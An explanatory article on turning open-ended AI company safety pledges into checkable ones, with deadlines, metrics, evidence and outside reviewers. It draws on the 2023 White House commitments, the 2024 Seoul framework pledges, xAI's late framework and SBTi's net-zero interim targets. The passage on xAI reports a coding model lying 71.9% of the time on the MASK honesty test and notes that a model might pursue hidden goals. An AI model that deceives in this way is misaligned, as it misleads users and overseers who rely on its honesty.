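# Adding milestones, reporting dates and metrics to AI safety pledges

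## Open-ended AI safety pledges and what would make them checkable

An AI safety pledge is an AI company's public promise about how it will keep its systems from doing serious harm. Companies have made these promises to governments, at international summits and in policies on their own websites. Many are open-ended, with no deadline and no stated test of whether the company has kept them. A checkable pledge states what the company will do, by when, how anyone can measure it and what evidence will show that it has been done. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and a few of the companies have proposed ways to make open-ended pledges checkable, including fixed delivery dates, interim targets, safety metrics, regular progress reports and legal duties to publish.

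### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out the commitments in about three pages. The companies promised to test new models for dangers, share what they learned about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on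 problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the first commitment, the signatories "commit to advancing ongoing research in AI safety" and give two fields as examples, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its decisions) and robustness against misuse. The seventh commitment has a looser version of this promise, in which companies "commit generally" to a list of goals that includes advancing AI safety research.

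An observer would find it hard to tell, a year or two later, whether a signatory had kept this promise. "Ongoing" research was already under way, so a company that carried on exactly as before could claim to have complied. "Advancing" specifies no amount, so a single paper could be enough. The signatories also did not define AI safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on their public record and had to use its own definition, which excluded Adobe's work on fairness. Adobe could fairly object that the seventh commitment, from which the paper took the phrase, names bias and discrimination in its heading about societal risks.

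When a pledge doesn't specify how much safety work is enough, nobody can prove whether a company has kept it. If a company closed its safety team but still published one paper a year, critics could not prove a breach. Even a company that tripled its safety budget would be unable to prove it had kept its word.

The pledge also has no definite end. The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they gave no one the job of deciding when that had happened. California now has a law that partly overlaps with the commitments, but it is unclear from the text whether a partial overlap in one state releases a signatory from any of them.

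### The parts of a checkable pledge

Five days after the announcement, two policy specialists at New America's Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme in Washington, published *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023). They asked for target dates, interim reports, independent audits and consequences for companies that fell short. Wang and colleagues later asked for a specific goal, a statement of what evidence would suffice, and periodic public reports. Together, these requests have six parts if the measure is counted separately from the evidence.

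| Part | What it settles | What the 2023 research promise has |
|---|---|---|
| Action or result | What the company will do or bring about | "Advancing" research, with two fields as examples |
| Date | When the promise falls due | None |
| Measure | How much is enough | None |
| Evidence | What would show an outsider that it happened | None for research; companies promised to disclose only their testing and safety procedures |
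| Checker | Who decides whether the company kept the promise | None |
| Consequence | What follows a miss | None |

Measure and evidence are easy to run together. Imagine a developer that promises to put a tenth of its researchers on safety work. The measure is the share of staff. The evidence might be a headcount that an auditor has compared with the payroll, and without something of the sort the public has only the company's word for the number. (The developer would also have to define safety work, or the Adobe problem returns.)

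A pledge can tie a duty to an event, such as the release of a model, instead of a calendar date. In the sixth White House commitment, for example, companies promised a report for every significant new public release within its scope. Event triggers suit AI because nobody knows when the next important model will arrive. But somebody has to decide whether the event has occurred, and under this commitment each company judges which of its own releases are "significant".

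When a pledge doesn't assign anyone to check it, the developer usually judges for itself whether it met its goals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, found that the voluntary commitments create no forum where the companies must justify their safety decisions. Outside researchers can check pledges, as Wang and colleagues did, but they see only what a company chooses to publish, so they may be unable to distinguish a company that kept a promise privately from one that broke it.

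The consequence for missing a commitment could be a fine, a duty to explain the failure publicly, or a duty to hold back a product until the company has fixed the problem. Morar and Trivedi wanted companies and civil society groups to agree on the penalties together. They also warned that without deadlines, a company in a fierce product race has little reason to prioritize public reporting.

Wang and colleagues added a condition that comes before all six parts: the promise should fit the company making it. All sixteen signatories accepted nearly the same text, including firms that mostly do not develop models and so had few weights to protect. A promise to protect weights means almost nothing from such a firm, however well the rest is drafted.

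### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

Promises also differ in what they are about, and this affects how much a date or a measure can do for them.

An input promise concerns the resources a company puts in. The third White House commitment is one, at least in its heading, where companies undertake to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against disloyal insiders. An activity promise concerns work that people carry out, such as the red-teaming in the first commitment, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find its dangers. The research promise is also an activity promise, though a loose one. An output is something the work produces, such as the published reports of the sixth commitment.

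An outcome is the result these efforts are meant to achieve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came close to promising one when it pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company removed this language in February 2026.

Promises about inputs are easier to check than promises about outcomes, which are the most worth having. Anyone with access to the accounts can add up a security budget, but a large budget may buy poor security. A promised activity may also fail to improve safety. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies promised to red-team their models without explaining how the findings would affect a decision to release one. A signatory could run every test, find something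 alarming and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

Pledges about outcomes are hard to check because the outcomes are hard to measure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that a risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomized controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic's own staff could not show whether the risk was high or low, an outsider had little hope of judging whether it was "acceptable".

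### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Most of the pledges that matter here come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Which companies count depends on the definition used. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. If a company trails the leaders, its best model yet could therefore fall outside the July wording but within September's. Neither text provides a scale for "overall more powerful".

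California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses a count of computing operations instead. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These thresholds are far easier to apply than a comparison of power, but they can become outdated as the technology changes, so the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

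A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer usually picks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. Staff test models against the threshold before release and often during training. When a model gets close, the developer must add protections, such as tighter security around the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. Many frameworks also set conditions under which the company will halt deployment or development until those protections are ready. These commitments take effect when specified conditions are met, and hardly any have calendar dates.

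METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that helped devise the idea of such frameworks in 2023, found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy. The frameworks also vary in precision. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. A company can therefore have a safety framework whose pledges are mostly open-ended.

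### From the 2023 pledges to law

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* recounts that an executive order in January 2025 revoked the federal safety requirements the Biden administration had introduced. Other steps came from companies and states. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 adopted key elements of that group's report. The law came into force on 1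 January 2026. The California Legislature lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. In the statute, lawmakers explained that publishing a framework had become good practice in the industry, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have also made their own proposals, most visibly Anthropic, whose February 2026 policy introduced a public list of safety goals and a regular risk report.

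### Precision and rigidity

Each detail that a drafter adds to a pledge makes a breach easier to see, but it also makes a mistaken promise harder to correct. Here, "rigidity" means this second effect, the disadvantage of having to honour a date, measure or method that has turned out to be wrong.

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but makes the right thing harder if it guessed badly. A badly chosen commitment may lead staff to spend their time on compliance when something else matters more, or to satisfy only the letter of a rule they think unreasonable, and the wider company may come to resent safety work. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the loosening of its policy, so he is partly defending a decision already made. His reasoning doesn't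 depend on his position, though, and he acknowledges the worry that vaguer policies leave a company more room to talk itself into what it already wanted to do.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone judging whether Anthropic kept a promise must first establish which version was in force at the time. Some revisions will have fixed mistakes and others may have removed an inconvenient duty, but an outsider can hardly tell which unless the company explains each change.

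Some parts of a pledge restrict a company more than others. A deadline for publishing a document commits a company to little more than writing it. Naming the exact test that a model must pass is riskier, because if advances in models make the test useless within a year, the company has to keep running it or break its word. Naming an outside checker hardly restricts the company's technical choices, though companies may resist it for other reasons, some of them reasonable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a developer that published everything about how it protects its model weights could make them easier to steal.

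## Rewriting a vague pledge as specific, provable actions

To find out whether companies had kept the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on each. They started each indicator from a verbatim phrase in the White House text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, take steps to advance privacy, and take steps to protect children?

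The researchers then wrote a test for each question. To pass the one on trust and safety, a company had to publicly name a trust and safety team and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. They adjusted the tests during scoring, as they found where they disagreed. This was sensible, but it means the companies could not have known in advance what would count.

The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for more. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

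### The scores

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. No company received credit for helping citizens understand AI, which was part of the eighth commitment.

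| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The paper's abstract reports an average of 17% for model weights, with eleven companies at zero, but its detailed scores give an average of 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics firm. The abstract counts it as a zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

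Because of default marks like these, a company's total depends partly on what business it is in. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points on watermarking because it makes no audio or image models. In the detailed scores, half of Palantir's 14 points came from commitments that the researchers thought did not apply to it.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero when the researchers found no public document that adequately showed it had done what it promised. It may have done nothing, done the work without mentioning it, or described the work in too little detail. IBM, for instance, sells security services to clients, but the researchers found no clear statement that it used them when training its own models, so it scored zero on all three questions about model weights. Apple described testing its models with internal and external red teams but scored zero for red-teaming, partly because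 it did not say which risks the teams had covered.

Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero on the others without breaking them. The study therefore measures disclosure, and its average score of 53% does not mean that companies broke nearly half their commitments.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think the test is fair, because the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also note that each weight-security indicator had been met by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without putting themselves at risk. That argument works well for disclosing that a programme to catch disloyal insiders exists, since knowing this hardly helps a thief, but it is weaker for the details an outsider would need to judge the programme's quality.

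Where a pledge's wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

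### Proposals for tighter wording

The researchers recommended making commitments precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. Drafters can put the exact goal and the required evidence in an appendix if the main text has to stay readable for the public.

A targeted commitment is tailored to one company or one role in the supply chain. The White House came closer to this in 2024 with its voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties suited to their platforms.

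To make the pledges verifiable, the researchers suggest that each company publish a transparency report six months after signing, listing what it did for each commitment. They especially want the reports to show whether the company did anything it would not have done anyway. This is probably their hardest request to meet, because only the company knows what it had planned, and it has an interest in crediting the pledge. A short account of existing work, published on the day of signing, would at least give readers a baseline for the later report.

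This idea is older than the White House commitments. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. It also warned that some important claims cannot be tested this way. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raised the concern that two people could read the same commitment and disagree about what the company had promised. It recommended that safety frameworks avoid ambiguous terms, state the pass and fail criteria for tests of models, and give enough detail for an outsider to carry out the framework independently.

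Small changes in wording can weaken a pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will". It also found that companies had loosened their own text. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August its framework said only "we may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI speeding up research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but later changed this to a comparison with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". These edits removed a firm action, a measure and a named checker. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them.

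### Rewriting "advance AI safety research"

The promise to advance AI safety research is a good one to practise on because the test for it was so easy to pass. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a company had produced research, or research tools, for building safeguards and running safety evaluations, and twelve of the sixteen companies had. Apple passed for publishing papers on AI safety, Nvidia for a toolkit for building safer chatbots, and Cohere for research grants and for letting people stress-test its system. OpenAI passed for its Preparedness Framework, which is not really research.

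A developer that wants to make this promise checkable could begin by stating the action: "We will study how well the safeguards on our models resist misuse, and publish the results." Under this wording, OpenAI's policy, Cohere's grants and papers on unrelated safety topics would no longer count. The company might reasonably worry about being tied to the wrong problem if its researchers discover a more urgent one, which is a reason to name a field of research and leave the choice of method open.

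Next, the pledge needs a date, such as the calendar year 2027. Without one, a company that has produced nothing can say that the work is under way, and a company with old papers can count those. Since discoveries don't arrive on schedule, a company can instead promise to report by a certain day what it tried, including what failed. The pledge should also allow a short delay with a fixed limit, because the company might find a serious flaw in December and need time to repair it before disclosing it.

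The metric is harder to choose. One short paper would satisfy the original wording, so the drafter could ask for two studies of the company's most capable public model, each reporting the share of attacks that got past the safeguards. The company could fairly object that the number two is arbitrary, and its staff could meet the requirement by splitting one study in half.

A pledge to complete a set number of studies with required contents is cruder than a pledge to achieve a result, such as halving the share of attacks that succeed, but the company has more control over whether it keeps the pledge. The share of attacks that succeed depends on who is attacking. A company could hit the target by testing its model against weak attacks, while an honest company could miss it because somebody had invented a stronger attack.

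As evidence, each study could state which version of the model the staff tested, what kinds of attack they tried and how many, and how they decided that an attack had worked. Otherwise the company could claim that its safeguards were strong without giving evidence. The company would probably object that a full account of successful attacks would show people how to misuse the model.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) suggests that a developer can show sensitive material to a qualified auditor and can limit its conclusion to what the accessible evidence supports. A developer that keeps its list of attacks secret could then claim that its safeguards held against the attacks it tried, but not that they are robust in general.

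Finally, someone outside the company has to check whether it kept its pledge, because companies that assess themselves tend to interpret their promises generously. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted public releases as information sharing, although Wang and colleagues were looking for something beyond public disclosure.

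A company could object that outside review is expensive and exposes its secrets, or that no suitable reviewer exists. The last objection has some merit, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that no mechanism currently exists for confirming companies' safety claims with confidence. But the proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, describes a qualified reviewer as a body with relevant expertise, independence from the company and an established way of protecting sensitive information. It lists METR and the national AI safety institutes among the candidates. The pledge should include similar qualifications, because a company that is free to choose anyone could choose a reviewer who knows little or depends on its goodwill.

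The finished pledge might read:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, we will publish at least two studies of how well our safeguards resist misuse. Each will test the most capable model we offer to the public at the time and state the model version, the kinds and number of attacks we tried, how we judged success and what share succeeded. We may delay a study by up to 90 days to fix a flaw. We may withhold details that would help an attacker, but we will show them to an outside reviewer who has expertise in AI security, a secure process for handling such material and no stake in our business. We will name the reviewer by 31 March 2027. By 30 June 2028, the reviewer will publish a verdict on whether we met these terms.

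The rewritten pledge is far longer than the original four words, and a company's lawyers would probably add more. But an outsider could now tell whether the company had kept it.

### The case for and against yes-or-no tests

The reviewer in this example has to answer yes or no. Wang and colleagues chose the same kind of test because it breaks a broad promise into questions that someone can answer, and because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's personal judgement. Many small answers can also give a more detailed picture.

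But a vague commitment is hard to score consistently, even with a yes-or-no question. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores at the first attempt, but they would have agreed on about half by tossing coins. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and how they applied to each company.

Yes-or-no tests also hide differences between companies. Google regularly publishes and funds AI safety research, but it got the same single point for it as Apple. Graded scales can record such differences. Alaga and colleagues proposed grades from A to F, and Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, would both have passed a yes-or-no question on outside audits. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for promising annual checks of compliance with its framework, and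 Anthropic 75% for a roughly annual review that covered only whether it had followed its procedures.

Grades are a poor way to settle whether a company kept its pledge. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about where "partially addressed", worth 25%, becomes "moderately addressed", worth 50%. Alaga and colleagues likewise expected that graders might struggle to tell their six grades apart. A company accused of breaking its pledge could dispute a grade indefinitely, but it would have trouble denying that it published one study after promising two.

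The drawback of this clarity is that a company gets no credit for doing more than the minimum. Morar and Trivedi warned in 2023 that, without civil society involved, the White House commitments could turn into a "narrow compliance exercise". The rewritten research pledge carries the same risk, because a company could meet it with two shallow studies using well-known attacks but would fail it with a single study that changed how the whole industry builds safeguards. To reduce this risk, the reviewer could also grade the quality of the research, with only the yes-or-no verdict deciding whether the company kept its promise.

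## Setting one delivery date: the Seoul commitments of 2024

The simplest way to tighten an open-ended pledge is to name one document and a deadline for publishing it. Sixteen AI companies made such a pledge in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025.

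### What the companies had to publish

The terms reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) specified what each company's document had to contain. The company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give examples. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. According to a closing note, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

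This pledge has a clear action and a deadline, and the published document is evidence that a signatory kept it. But the signatories didn't say who would check compliance, what would happen if one of them missed the deadline, or whether a draft would count. They also tied the deadline to France's summit instead of a calendar date, so postponing the summit would have moved the deadline too.

### Who delivered

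Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated with new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, gives this picture for March 2025:

| Status in March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic, Nvidia |
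| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the original sixteen signatories published something, but that count overstates the deadline's effect. As METR noted in August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed. The other thirteen are a better measure, and seven of them produced a framework or a draft.

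At least four of the seven did so in February 2025, the month of the summit. Microsoft labelled its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "Version 1 (February 2025)", and xAI dated its draft the day of the deadline. A March 2025 edition of the comparison by METR (2025) links to a Cohere file with "february-2025" in its name and an Amazon file whose name ends in what look like the dates 7 and 9 February. This timing suggests that the deadline affected when companies published, although some might have written a framework anyway.

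Most of the companies that missed the deadline did not publish a framework afterwards. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from the same twelve companies as in March. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) in June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, advised both to publish one. After February 2025 these companies had no other deadline to meet, so further delay had few consequences for them.

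The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, found in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Since only six original signatories lacked a framework or draft, about four of the ten must have published something that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Meta and xAI were among them. Outsiders could easily agree on whether a company had published a document, but they had to use judgement to decide whether it satisfied the pledge.

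### Comparison with the undated pledges of 2023

These results and the scores that Wang and colleagues gave companies on the White House commitments measure different things, and comparing them is not a controlled test. Publishing one policy is easier than improving security or changing how a company tests its models. The signatories also differed, and the companies at Seoul had other reasons to write a framework, including an approaching summit and European rules that would require something similar.

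A fairer comparison is the work needed to check each pledge, which was less for the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own tests to assess the 2023 commitments. For Seoul, the Midas Project announced its results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, and METR could track delivery with a list of links.

In the Seoul text, the companies also reaffirmed promises on all eight subjects of the White House commitments, but without a date. METR's list and the Midas Project's tracker both follow the frameworks, which did have a date.

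### xAI's missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework on the day of the Seoul deadline. xAI (2025) intended it to apply only to "future models not currently in development" and had not yet decided most of the numbers. For a test of practical virology, for example, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". METR listed the draft among the published policies, while the Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that fell short.

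The draft also set a new deadline, three months from 10 February: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The Midas Project noticed when 10 May passed without a new version, and the technology press reported it within days, first Wiggers (2025) in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* and then Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

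xAI had two possible excuses. A plan is weaker than a promise, and xAI had also issued a copy of the draft dated 20 February, with the same sentence about three months, which would move the deadline to 20 May. Neither excuse would have lasted long. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, which was 102 days after the first possible deadline and 92 days after the second.

The delay mattered because xAI released a major model in the meantime. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in July that the company had launched Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish for a model. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's scores on hacking tests exceeded the example thresholds in the February draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version. The draft might not have covered Grok 4 anyway,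 since it excluded models already in development.

In the final version, xAI kept two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has little to do with catastrophic risk. In one MASK question, a model acting as a zoo's marketing assistant has to tell a tourist whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model could answer such questions honestly and still pursue hidden goals. The post also argued that a 50% limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

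Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, that a week after publishing this limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher disagreed, arguing that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own.

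xAI could contest the breach of its threshold by arguing about which models the threshold covered, but it could not dispute that its final framework was late, because anyone could check the date. This is the main benefit of setting a date, and it is useful even though nobody could penalise xAI for the delay. It's unclear whether the publicity led xAI to publish the final version sooner.

### Whether the deadline bought substance

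Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed scores of the companies' published frameworks. They scored all twelve against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

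| Area | What the criteria cover | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown risks, and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, thresholds, when to halt | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
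| Risk governance | Who decides, audits, board oversight | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The companies never promised to match the nuclear industry, so a low total doesn't prove that they broke the Seoul pledge. Their scores on the criteria closest to the pledge are better evidence.

The companies had promised thresholds that someone could check, but eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for expressing their capability thresholds in numbers. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. The researchers also found no company with a measurable standard for how well its safeguards against misuse must work. This seems slightly unfair to xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like such a standard, but it describes the others fairly.

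The companies had also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, but none documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, for example, committed to halting further development at its highest capability level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29% in these scores, and the other nine average 16%. This might mean that frameworks written to meet a deadline are thinner, but the early companies also had more time to revise theirs, and two of them had unusually well-developed safety policies to begin with. Google DeepMind, the third, scored 20%, slightly below G42 and Meta, which published after signing. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.)

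The gap between the typical framework and the best available practice was widest in governance, where companies can't blame immature science. A company needs no scientific advance to put an executive in charge of risk or set up a risk committee, yet the median score for each was zero. G42 scored 90% for its committee, which shows that a high score was achievable. Immature science may explain some weaknesses in other areas, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what a model can do.

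These scores measure the documents, but the pledge also required companies to follow their frameworks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. It could not determine how much of their frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

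Some frameworks have changed since Stelling and colleagues scored them. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and xAI (2026) has published a version that also covers harmful manipulation. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

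The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but they could change their approach if they publicly explained why. A company with a pause pledge in its framework in February 2025 met the deadline even if it dropped the pledge within a year.

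## Breaking a distant goal into interim targets: the record of corporate net-zero pledges

The companies at Seoul had less than nine months to deliver, so whoever made the promise could expect to still be in the job when it fell due. A company that pledges net zero by 2050 promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions almost to nothing by then and to remove from the air as much as it still emits. A chief executive who made this promise in 2020 will probably have retired before anyone can check the result, and each successor has a reason to leave the expensive cuts to the next one. An AI company's promise to keep its future systems safe has the same weakness.

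Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that 1,245 of 1,987 large listed companies had a net-zero target, up from 417 in December 2020, but 385 of the 1,245 had no clear plan for meeting it. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that 56% of the companies they assessed fell short of the Paris climate goals for 2050. A larger share, around three-quarters, fell short for the nearer dates of 2027–28 and 2035.

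Climate campaigners and standard-setters responded by asking for interim targets, which are measurable goals on the way to the distant one. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity that sets standards for corporate climate targets, runs the best-known system. SBTi (2026) reported that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. Only 2,325 of them had a validated net-zero target as well as an interim one.

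### How SBTi gets from 2050 to a figure for 2030

SBTi (2026) published Version 2.0 of its net-zero standard in June. It takes effect in February 2027, but companies can still set targets under Version 1 until the end of that year. Both versions start from a baseline, which is the company's measured emissions in a chosen year. Companies divide these emissions into direct emissions from their own operations (scope 1), emissions from the electricity and heat they buy (scope 2), and emissions from their suppliers and customers (scope 3).

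The company then sets a near-term target. Under the first version of the standard, this target covered five to ten years, according to BSR's *The New SBTi Standard Places Science at the Heart of Corporate Net-Zero*. Version 2.0 fixes the period at five years but allows a shorter first cycle. It also makes the near-term target compulsory and the net-zero target optional, though the near-term target must still fit a path to net zero by 2050.

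SBTi's formula for the level due in any year is simple:

> Level due = baseline × (1 − yearly rate × years since the baseline)

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025, all from its own operations, and needs a target for 2030. In its April 2026 method appendix, SBTi (2026) expects a 90% cut in such emissions by 2050. Spread evenly over 25 years, this is 3.6% of the baseline a year, but SBTi sets a minimum of 4.2%. The company must therefore cut its emissions by 21% by 2030, to 79,000 tonnes. The same formula gives 91,600 tonnes for 2027, so an outsider can see by then whether the company is behind.

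Under the rule in force until April 2026, this company would have had to cut emissions by 8.4% a year, leaving only 58,000 tonnes in 2030. A company with a 2026 baseline would have had to cut 10.5% a year. Both rates produce a 42% cut by 2030, so companies that started later had to cut faster. SBTi dropped the rule because the required rates were far above what was technically feasible or necessary for net zero by 2050. The new rule is more realistic, but it requires smaller cuts by 2030 from a company that waited until 2025 to start.

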